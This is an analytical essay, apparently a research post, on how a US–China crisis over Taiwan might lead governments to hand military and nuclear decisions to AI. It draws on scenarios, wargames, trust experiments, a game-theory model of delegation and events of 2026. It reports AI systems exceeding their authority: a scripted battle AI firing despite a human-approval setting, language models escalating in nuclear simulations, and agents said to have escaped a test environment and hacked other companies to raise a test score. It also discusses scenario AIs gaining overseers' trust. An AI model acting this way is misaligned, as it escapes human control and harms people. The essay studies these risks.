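The second factor covers great powers joining on opposite sides. During the Cold War the product never led to a direct war between the superpowers, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute to the last factor. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other directly, and could deny responsibility for what their proxies did. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to shorten the time for decisions and make denial harder, which would make escalation more likely and de-escalation less likely. The possible flashpoints they list include the South China Sea, Sudan, and India and Pakistan, which for the first time have rival great powers behind them. They stress that they are judging only the direction of these effects, so the model describes a possible route to a crisis but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

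A US–China crisis could begin with neither leader thinking about AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the possibility that leaders realise during a war how important advanced AI is, then start secret crash programmes and attack each other's data centres.

### How AI could cause the crisis

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the AI race could itself lead to war. They note that writers since Thucydides have blamed war on one state growing faster than another, and argue that AI that helps build better AI could shift the balance of power far more quickly than ordinary economic growth. This gives the state falling behind a reason to act while it still can.

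Fear of a first strike adds to the pressure. A superior AI might locate the submarines and mobile launchers that carry a rival's nuclear missiles, or run a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. A government that expects its deterrent to fail soon may be quick to strike in a crisis, even if its fear is unfounded.

Both sides also have to guess at the balance of power. Planes and missiles are fairly easy to count, but existing tests measure AI capability badly. One side may have broken into the other's networks undetected. Each government could therefore enter a confrontation expecting to win. In the worst case, they would make these judgements under time pressure, from a flood of AI-generated data, while third parties spread false information.

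The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, that this period of uncertainty is the main danger. She concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would end the uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps's solution also depends on openness, but governments racing each other have strong reasons to hide what they can do.

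Rendall and colleagues are not sure that these fears would lead to an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could see the rival's AI improving explosively. AI could also make peace easier, for instance by monitoring arms control agreements. And China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking such a race.

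If AI causes the crisis, the timing problem largely disappears. Nobody would attack data centres to stop an intelligence explosion unless AI was already very capable or seemed about to be. The rough estimate of 23 percent excludes such crises, so it is too low in this respect.

### Would nuclear deterrence hold?

James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the RAND collection, thinks that AI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. He argues that nuclear weapons matter so much because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries. To escape nuclear deterrence, a state with superior AI would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

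A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If it took 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 percent. The attacker couldn't be confident that each step was that reliable, and the defender could lower the odds by using decoys or cutting its nuclear command systems off from outside networks.

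Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If missiles stopped working, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could hide their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. States can also develop countermeasures before superintelligence arrives. CFR's *Confrontation Over Taiwan*, updated in September 2026, treats a recent Chinese missile test as a sign that China has become better able to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

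This supports the reader who thought that the United States surrenders too easily in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. But Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in that case. He also questions how useful it is to define an intelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine.

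The countermeasures also take time, and some are dangerous. For example, missiles that need no contact after launch are safe from hackers, but nobody can call them back. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so fear that a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike is impossible.

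If Fearon is right, leaders have less reason to panic about losing the AI race, but they could still fight over Taiwan. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Taiwan is one of his examples of what they might bid for. Better targeting could also help China knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack, although he expects AI to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory.

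### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that fear of attack could keep the peace. They argued that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Since every state knows this, they expected that all would be deterred from trying. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

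The main criticism is that the threat is either too weak or too hard to believe. Threats of cyberattack are believable, but the attacks may not stop a well-protected project. Bombs would probably do more, but few people would expect a government to bomb a nuclear power over a training run. Rendall and colleagues share this doubt with critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. It is also unclear when a state should carry out the threat, because progress towards superintelligence, unlike a nuclear attack, is gradual and mostly hidden. Mueller adds that a covert attack may leave the victim unsure whom to punish, which makes sabotage harder to deter with threats of retaliation.

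In several of the scenarios, sabotage has little immediate effect or makes the conflict worse. American cyberattacks do DeepCent little immediate damage in *AI 2027*. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, American sabotage leads to the blockade of Taiwan, which suggests that threatening sabotage to prevent a crisis could cause one.

Players in the tabletop exercise that accompanies *AI 2027* regularly resort to sabotage. AI Futures Project says that in more than 30 runs, cyberattacks always occurred, China "sometimes" invaded Taiwan, and "a few" games escalated to a third world war, but it gives no exact counts. Most runs ended with superintelligence. In some, the governments were "asleep at the wheel" and ceded power to the leading company, so a handover happened without leaders deciding under pressure.

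These results suggest that people who take the roles seriously find a Taiwan war plausible but not inevitable. The results can't show whether a crisis would come before advanced AI, because every game starts after a company has built a superhuman coder. Many of the players have been AI researchers, congressional staff or journalists, who may take AI more seriously than the leaders they were playing.

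### Would a war speed AI up?

People often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, as evidence that war speeds up technology. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to develop human-level AI. But a war over Taiwan would threaten the programme's main input, advanced chips, because a large share of the world's supply comes from the island.

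If China blockaded Taiwan, or either side destroyed TSMC's chip factories, the chips already in data centres would keep working. But new chips would become scarce, and companies could no longer build the larger clusters they had planned for their next models. They would have to divide their existing chips among training, experiments and running models for customers. A government that wanted 100,000 AI analysts for the war would take computing power from the researchers building a better model.

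How much of its AI chip supply the United States would lose in a Taiwan crisis depends on when the crisis happens. In *AI 2027*, Taiwan makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips, but in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a blockade cuts the supply by only 40 percent by late 2034. Both numbers are assumptions in a story, but they are consistent with a warning from one of Trump's advisers, reported by Kapper, that the American chip supply chain would not be ready for a crisis within five years.

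Estimates of the delay vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report in which other firms need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a more pessimistic discussion in which world production of processors falls to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Much of TSMC's advantage lies in what a small number of engineers know, so the delay would depend heavily on whether they survived and whom they were willing to work for.

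If the world's stock of AI chips normally doubles every year, it would grow 3.2-fold over the shorter delay of 20 months. A war that stopped all new supply for that long would therefore leave the world with less than a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The real loss would be smaller, since TSMC's factory in Arizona and the American chipmaker Intel would keep producing.

A single project could avoid much of this loss. The White House plan in *AI 2027* to pool American data centres would give OpenBrain 2.5 times as much computing power, equal to about 16 months of growth at the same rate of doubling. If a president used a war to justify this, the leading project would have more computing power for over a year than it would have had in peacetime, provided that its share would otherwise have stayed the same, while everyone else would have less. A handover of power to AI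 may depend more on the strongest system than on the average one.

Existing chips are most valuable if AI can already do research. The takeoff in *AI 2027* comes largely from better algorithms, which automated researchers could keep discovering with the chips they had. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, the war comes before AI can do research, and progress almost stops. A chip shortage would therefore probably delay takeoff much more if it came before AI companies had automated their research.

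Extra money would help less than it did in the Manhattan Project, at least at first, because it can't buy more chips than existing factories can make. It could pay for new chip factories, but these take years to build. It could also pay for using existing AI in weapons and headquarters, though Fearon warns that even this takes time. If an AI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of details and train the forces that use it. Kempkey and colleagues expect wars to speed up military competition in AI, because fighting shows which systems work and spreads them to other armies. A long war might therefore put a lot of AI into military use while better models arrived more slowly.

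One commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* pointed out that a war would also stop trade between the world's leading industrial power and one of its biggest customers, and that attacks on power grids would shut down data centres on both sides. The disruption might delay dangerous AI, but researchers wouldn't necessarily be able to use the time to make it safer. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that secrecy, assassinations and attacks on data centres would leave little room for safety research or for any agreement between the two governments.

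It's harder to say which country would gain. China also depends on Taiwan for many of its chips, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China. China's own chip factories would probably survive unless the United States bombed them, but they aren't yet very competitive. Another commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* thought the loss of Taiwan could leave the two countries about equal in computing power. In that case, neither OpenBrain nor DeepCent would have a lead to give up if its AI turned out to be misaligned, and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on such a lead.

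A crisis without much fighting would do far less damage to AI development. If China seized the Pratas Islands or threatened a blockade, both governments would be frightened, but the factories would keep working. The crisis might even speed up Chinese AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China could use such pressure to extract concessions, such as looser American export controls or access to technology from TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. Washington might agree if it didn't yet see advanced AI as a matter of national survival. Some bargaining over Taiwan's security is already under way. Since visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan of about $14 billion, which he has called a "negotiating chip".

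## How fear of a rival turns into delegation

If a crisis over Taiwan comes while AI is good enough to rely on, leaders can hand some decisions to AI systems, which are faster than their officials but might fail disastrously. In the scenarios, fear of the rival usually persuades them to do so. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its network because of Chinese spies, and China's leaders in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* give an AI nearly a billion robots because they expect the conflict to get worse. A simple calculation shows when fear should have this effect.

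### When it makes sense to delegate

Suppose a leader must decide whether to let an AI system run the country's missile defences and choose how to answer an attack. The rival faces the same decision, and the leader believes the rival will delegate with probability q. If only the rival delegates, the leader falls behind and suffers a loss, L. If only the leader delegates, the leader gains an advantage, g. If both make the same choice, neither gets ahead.

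Each system also has a chance p of causing a disaster, such as sinking a ship by mistake and starting a war. A disaster does damage D to both countries, whichever system caused it, and a second disaster does no further damage.

Delegating brings an expected benefit of qL + (1 − q)g. Its cost is the added risk of disaster. If the rival holds back, the leader's own system adds pD to the expected damage. If the rival delegates too, the leader's system makes a difference only when the rival's doesn't fail, so it adds p(1 − p)D. The leader should therefore delegate if

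qL + (1 − q)g > qp(1 − p)D + (1 − q)pD

For the cases below, this means that the leader delegates once q rises above

(pD − g) / (L − g + p²D)

The numbers in this table are invented, with g at 20 and D at 300. Only their relative sizes matter.

| Chance that a system causes a disaster | Threshold for q if lagging costs 40 | Threshold for q if lagging costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.16 |
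| 30% | Never delegates | 0.80 |

With a fairly reliable system and moderate harm from lagging, the leader delegates if the rival is more than 43 percent likely to do so. A crisis could easily double that harm, because a slow defence that would only embarrass a country in peacetime might now lose it a war. The threshold then falls to 16 percent. Doubt about the system makes the leader less willing to delegate: if the chance of disaster is 30 percent, the leader either needs to be 80 percent sure that the rival will delegate or never delegates.

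Both governments can end up worse off this way. Suppose p is 10 percent and L is 40. If both hold back, neither loses anything. If both delegate, the chance that at least one system causes a disaster is 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, an expected loss of 57 each. But a leader who is sure the rival will delegate still does better by delegating too, because holding back would mean a loss of 40 plus a 10 percent chance of disaster, an expected loss of 70. If the leader is sure the rival will hold back, holding back is better, since the gain of 20 from delegating is smaller than the added risk of 30. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side wants to do what the other does, so a promise that both could check would be very valuable.

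Such a promise stops working if leaders trust their own systems too much. A leader who puts the chance of disaster below g/D, here about 7 percent, finds the advantage alone worth the risk and delegates even if the rival is certain to hold back.

Extreme fear has a similar effect. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, a leader who is certain that the rival will delegate adds at most 75 to the expected damage by doing the same. If lagging does 80 in damage, this leader delegates however unreliable the systems are. When both systems are very unreliable, the rival's will probably cause a disaster anyway, so switching on a second adds little to the expected damage.

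The calculation leaves out partial delegation, in which leaders ask an AI for advice, keep a veto or require approval for each shot. Leaders also have to guess p, often with help from the company that built the system. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain assures the President that its systems are fully obedient, which amounts to telling him that p is close to zero. And p may rise in a crisis, when a system faces conditions that nobody tested it in.

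### Who trusts a machine's advice?

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its record justifies, and algorithm aversion means ignoring one that deserves trust. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

The participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they saw ten planes with some features hidden and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the participants could change their answer. The adviser was described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Some participants read that it had been tested extensively, others that testing was still going on.

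Participants who knew the least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. People seem more willing to defer to AI when they know something about it than when they know very little or a lot. If so, a cabinet that has used chatbots for a year or two may be at a risky stage. However, some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake.

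Participants also deferred to the AI more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who had got them all right. Leaders in a crisis over Taiwan would face a hard problem with hardly any practice, so on this evidence they would be somewhat more willing to defer.

Soldiers may behave differently from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of about the same age who had taken the same test in the earlier survey. It focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the AI contradicted their first answer, cadets wrongly gave in to it 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent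 for the public. In only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent when it hadn't). In terms of the calculation, they adjusted to what they knew about p. Testing made hardly any difference to the public's answers.

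Both groups were far more likely to reject good advice from the AI than to accept bad advice. Cadets wrongly kept their own answer in 44.4 percent of the contested rounds, and members of the public did so in 45.1 percent. This counts against any scenario in which frightened officers rush to trust a machine. But rejecting correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after overriding their Aegis system, which had correctly identified it as civilian.

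These experiments measure trust in a single piece of advice. No lives depended on the answers, there was no rival who might be automating faster, and participants couldn't let the AI fire by itself. The advice was also right or wrong at random, whereas an AI that a government relied on would probably have a long record of being right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. People check a system less carefully the better it performs, which is how Agent-5 gains the American government's trust in *AI 2027*.

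Training individual officers also doesn't help much if their institution has already decided how far to trust an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust it more than they should, and that well-trained officers would then follow those procedures.

### A Taiwan crisis in a conference room

The closest thing to a direct test is a wargame that Jacquelyn Schneider directs at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. A player's brief (Hoover Institution, 2023) sets the game in 2026, as China sends more and larger groups of aircraft into the air defence zone around Taiwan. Joshua Keating, a Vox journalist, played a version of the game in autumn 2025 with political staffers and China specialists in Washington, and describes what happened in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026).

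Keating's team played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who advise Xi Jinping. The crisis began when the United States announced a package of missiles for Taiwan. China held huge exercises, an American aircraft carrier arrived with Australian and Japanese forces, and a Chinese maritime militia fired on an American helicopter without killing anyone. By then the area had too many ships and aircraft for commanders to track.

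The Chinese naval commander then asked for permission to switch on a new AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region, tell friend from foe and fire in response to threats. It had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests, but nobody had used it in combat. After a tense discussion, the team recommended switching it on in a mode that required their final order before it fired.

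A few days later the hub malfunctioned and opened fire on an American vessel, killing several soldiers, and the two countries came close to war. The malfunction was part of the script, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems fail, but it does show that a human in the loop is a safeguard only if the machine follows that setting. For Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official whom Keating interviewed, the minimum standard for human control is that a system must not exceed the authority people have given it.

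All the groups that played the game that day kept a human in the loop and refused to let the system fire by itself, however dangerous the crisis became. They did so despite having a rival, a deadline and assurances that the system was reliable, which is evidence against the second link in the chain.

But fear of losing its ships did lead the team to switch on an untested system in the middle of a crisis, and to go as far as the option that seemed safe. That option also had less serious drawbacks in the game than it would in a real battle, because no ship sank while the players were deciding. Real commanders who lost a ship because an approval came ten seconds late might change the setting the next day.

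It would help to know what more senior people would do, and Schneider's earlier game about a fast nuclear crisis shows that they are willing to take part in such games. The players in its 115 runs included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*.

### Games in which the AI gives the orders

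In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider said a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. An essay in War on the Rocks adds that wargames produce human data, because players bring their careers, professional beliefs and attitudes to risk. Many of the best-known recent "wargames" with AI have no human players, so they can't show whether a leader would delegate, only what might happen afterwards. They are therefore evidence about p, and about what a leader who read them ought to believe.

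In the most widely reported study, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini play through simulated nuclear crises. According to Keating, the models were extremely likely to make nuclear threats and to use tactical nuclear weapons, which they treated as "legitimate strategic options, not moral thresholds". Schneider has found similar results when popular chatbots play her games, though other researchers have got models to suggest less escalatory options by changing the instructions.

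*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, finds that such results offer limited insight into real escalation. It still recommends using AI to explore how crises might unfold, since there are few real ones to learn from, but leaving the decisions to people.

League and Dawson (2026) had trouble reproducing the effect at first. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. They expected the crisis to escalate because it had in Payne's study and earlier ones. The players made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war for several turns, so League and Dawson raised the stakes by giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons.

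Results also differ when people and AI play the same side. In a Taiwan Strait game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), people played one version of the US National Security Council and an AI played the other. The people kept raising the stakes and signalling that they would confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This was a single game, but it suggests that handing a crisis to AI doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. The Stanford study *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) also found that experts and language models behaved differently in a wargame.

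In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, one question many times, which avoided the complications of a game. The model played the leader of a nuclear power and rated its support for an invasion from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied seven conditions, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths, across five kinds of war, and ran each of the 640 versions 100 times, for a total of 64,000 answers.

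The average was 30 in a scenario that closely resembles Taiwan, in which the country claims a self-governing island, compared with 35 overall. When the model instead led a country deciding whether to defend such an island, the average rose to 43, and almost a third of the answers were above 50. Strong public support at home added about 26 points, and good odds of victory added about 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and foreign condemnation each subtracted roughly 5 to 10.

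The models gave little weight to a closing window of opportunity in most of the scenarios, although it did matter in the one about seizing the island. Leaders in many of the stories act on this "now or never" reasoning, so an AI adviser that gave it little weight might calm a frightened president. But Chupilkin found that more sophisticated models gave it more weight, and even the models in this study were several generations behind those available in late 2026.

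The models also differed widely. On the same kind of question, GPT-4o scored 2 on average and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 39. A government that replaced one adviser with the other could change its foreign policy sharply without meaning to, and two governments that bought different systems would struggle to predict each other. This spread is better evidence of danger than any single alarming result because it suggests that developers, let alone presidents, don't know how such a system would behave in a real war.

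| Study | Who makes the decisions | What it can show about delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 members of the public | Whether people accept an AI's advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Whether military training changes this |
| Hoover's Taiwan game, in Keating | Political staffers and China specialists | Whether people let an AI fire by itself in a crisis |
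| National Security Institute | A human team and an AI | How an AI's choices differ from people's |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Experts and language models | How an AI's choices differ from people's |
| Payne, in Keating | AI models | Only how the models behave |
| League and Dawson | AI models | Only how the models behave |
| Chupilkin | AI models | Only how the models behave |

### What the Pentagon has done

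The United States had a directive on autonomous weapons before the current AI boom and issued the present version in 2023. Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of a national policy to ensure human oversight of the use of force, but Horowitz has pointed out that American policy doesn't require a person to approve each action. No general ban therefore prevents the Pentagon from giving standing authority to a system that previously needed human approval for each action.

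The United States is also preparing weapons for the crisis that these scenarios describe. Under an initiative that began in the Biden administration, it is developing fleets of small, cheap drones with AI, which could create a "hellscape" for a Chinese invasion force off Taiwan. Rivalry with China is clearly encouraging military automation here, even in peacetime. Keating reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth is pushing for much wider use of AI throughout the armed forces.

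The war with Iran in 2026 showed how much commanders already rely on AI. The American military used Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors to help find targets. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps had used Maven to do with twenty people what a targeting cell in the Iraq war did with more than two thousand. Against Iran, Maven gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time. Ukraine and Israel have used AI in similar ways.

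People still made the decisions to strike. But a commander who has to judge a hundred times as many targets in a day can't examine each one as carefully, so formal approval gives less control than it used to, even if the rules stay the same.

In the Iran war, the United States delegated to AI for the gain g. It had little reason to fear the loss L from falling behind, because Iran had no comparable AI. The war shows that leaders delegate readily when it is useful and the enemy is weak, but not what they would do against an enemy that could punish a mistake. At least 175 people, most of them children, died when an American strike mistakenly hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. A similar mistake in China could start a much larger war, which would make D far higher and should make leaders more careful.

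Kempkey and colleagues, who study wars that are not between great powers, see the same two pressures. Fighting leaves armed forces short of time and people, which favours quick deployment, but they also want weapons that behave reliably. They are more likely to choose a safer system if it is almost as fast and capable as the alternative.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon argued about this trade-off with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic reportedly insisted that the military never use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because it wanted a person to make life-or-death decisions. Pentagon officials reportedly wanted to use Claude without needing the company's permission, and threatened to block Anthropic from the whole government. The military still used Claude in the operation against Iran only days after the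 argument came to a head, according to the ChinaTalk podcast transcript *Iran + Anthropic*.

The dispute partly supports the scenarios, because the government threatened a leading American developer in an attempt to remove limits on AI. In a crisis with China the pressure would be stronger, and a company that refused could expect to lose the contract to a competitor.

But officials can object to a company's veto without planning to let the AI decide. They may simply think that elected governments, not private companies, should make the rules for war. In *AI 2027* the President gives up power because he trusts OpenBrain's model, whereas here the Pentagon was trying to increase its own control over a model. The Pentagon would also be giving up power if it used its freedom to remove people from the loop, but the dispute alone doesn't show that it will.

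### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI is known to have come closest to causing a US–China clash through an intelligence report, not an autonomous weapon. The report, which circulated through the American military in spring 2026, during the Iran war, stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it.

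An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo, and American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials discovered that the AI-generated intelligence was false, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction, and that the technology industry's worries about rogue AI distract people from dangers like this one. The extinction claim is too strong, because boarding a ship is far less serious than nuclear war and both governments would have had several chances to de-escalate. But Biddle is right that the AI had no hostile aims and was under direct human supervision throughout.

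The incident shows that even the lowest degree of delegation can be dangerous in a tense period. One analyst used AI for advice, other officers read the result as ordinary intelligence, and the military began to act on it. Rules about who may fire a weapon would not have applied, because people were going to carry out the operation. The officers probably took the report more seriously because a war was under way and nuclear material was involved. Officials caught the mistake only shortly before the operation, and they might have missed it with less time or if several such reports had arrived together.

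Keating notes that the top American general in South Korea told reporters he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions. This kind of delegation spreads through habit, without orders, and a crisis would make it more influential because officers would have less time to consult other people.

### China's promise to keep commanders

To estimate q, a leader needs to know what the other side is doing, and American leaders can learn only a little about this from China's public statements. The *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, has for years published articles saying that AI can't replace commanders. In its account, machines may sort sensor data and draft options, but people remain in charge. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the military can still keep people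 in charge.

China has at least one political reason to keep humans in control of decisions to fire. The Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the army, and a system that made those decisions itself would weaken that control. Yet Xi has been purging his generals, and a leader who distrusts them might prefer a machine that has no political ambitions. The machine would also need fewer experienced officers at a time when many have lost their jobs. These are guesses about motives.

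An American president couldn't rely on a newspaper's assurances. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, both governments break such a promise. In reality, too, cheating would be hard to prevent, because the difference between a weapon that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a single software setting. Inspectors can verify limits on missile launchers by counting them, but here they would have to examine the software and make sure that nobody changed it after they left. The assurance game ends well only if each side can believe the other, and so far neither has much reason to.

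### Who may launch nuclear weapons

The two governments have come closest to agreement on decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any such decision. Experts in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discuss this as only a starting point. In Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress also made it American policy that AI should not undermine the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

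AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that governments are unlikely ever to let machines decide on a nuclear launch. The calculation supports this for countries that are confident they could retaliate after an attack. They gain little by launching a few minutes sooner, so g and L are small, while D could include the destruction of both countries. Even a chance of failure well below one percent would be too high.

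A country that isn't confident of surviving a first strike has more reason to automate. Rendall and colleagues mention the precedent of the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. They think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Fear that a rival's AI could make a successful first strike possible would give more states this reason to automate.

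Leaders might also automate to make a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The logic resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other driver knows that only they can prevent a crash.

Keating recounts that Horowitz had earlier imagined how this might have worked in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy could have programmed ships to fire automatically on any Soviet vessel that tried to run the American blockade. Soviet leaders who doubted that Kennedy would risk nuclear war might still have believed that the ships would fire. But Kennedy would also have had to trust the machines not to make a mistake, and Horowitz thinks militaries in a crisis value information and control over decisions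 more than almost anything else.

This motive is missing from the simple calculation, where the rival doesn't react to what the leader does. A government that delegated out of fear would have no reason to tell anyone, but one that delegated as a threat would have to announce that it was breaking its promise, because a threat works only if the enemy knows about it. The outcry at home and among allies could strongly discourage it from delegating.

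The promises are also vague. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in a nuclear launch, but notes that governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to account. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and communications.

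Such guidance would have to cover much more than the final launch order. AI can help detect a missile launch, judge where the missile is going and suggest a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide would see little except what these systems reported. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. AI might recognise a false alarm that tired officers would believe, or raise one that nobody had time to check. In Critch's flash war story, people still control the launch, but this doesn't save anyone because they act on a false warning.

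Delegating decisions about ordinary weapons can also make nuclear war more likely. Stephen Herzog, an arms control specialist whom Keating interviewed, imagines the US trying to destroy a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile. The launch fails, so an AI battle management system reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is a sensible way to hit the target, and it breaks no promise about nuclear launch. But Chinese officers can't tell what kind of warhead the new missile carries, and they have seconds rather than minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack has begun.

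## Whether warnings would be overruled and misaligned AIs would exploit the crisis

A government that has delegated too much to AI can still recover if it listens to people who discover that something is wrong. In *AI 2027*, leaders hear such a warning and vote 6–4 to carry on, because the evidence is circumstantial and China is two months behind. In Veld's scenario, a president with inconclusive evidence switches off the strongest American AI. AI companies faced smaller versions of this choice several times in 2026 and responded in different ways.

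### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August.

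Another warning came in early August from tests of a forthcoming OpenAI model called Astra. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI slowed down because of the kind of uncertainty that OpenBrain's leaders treat as a reason to continue.

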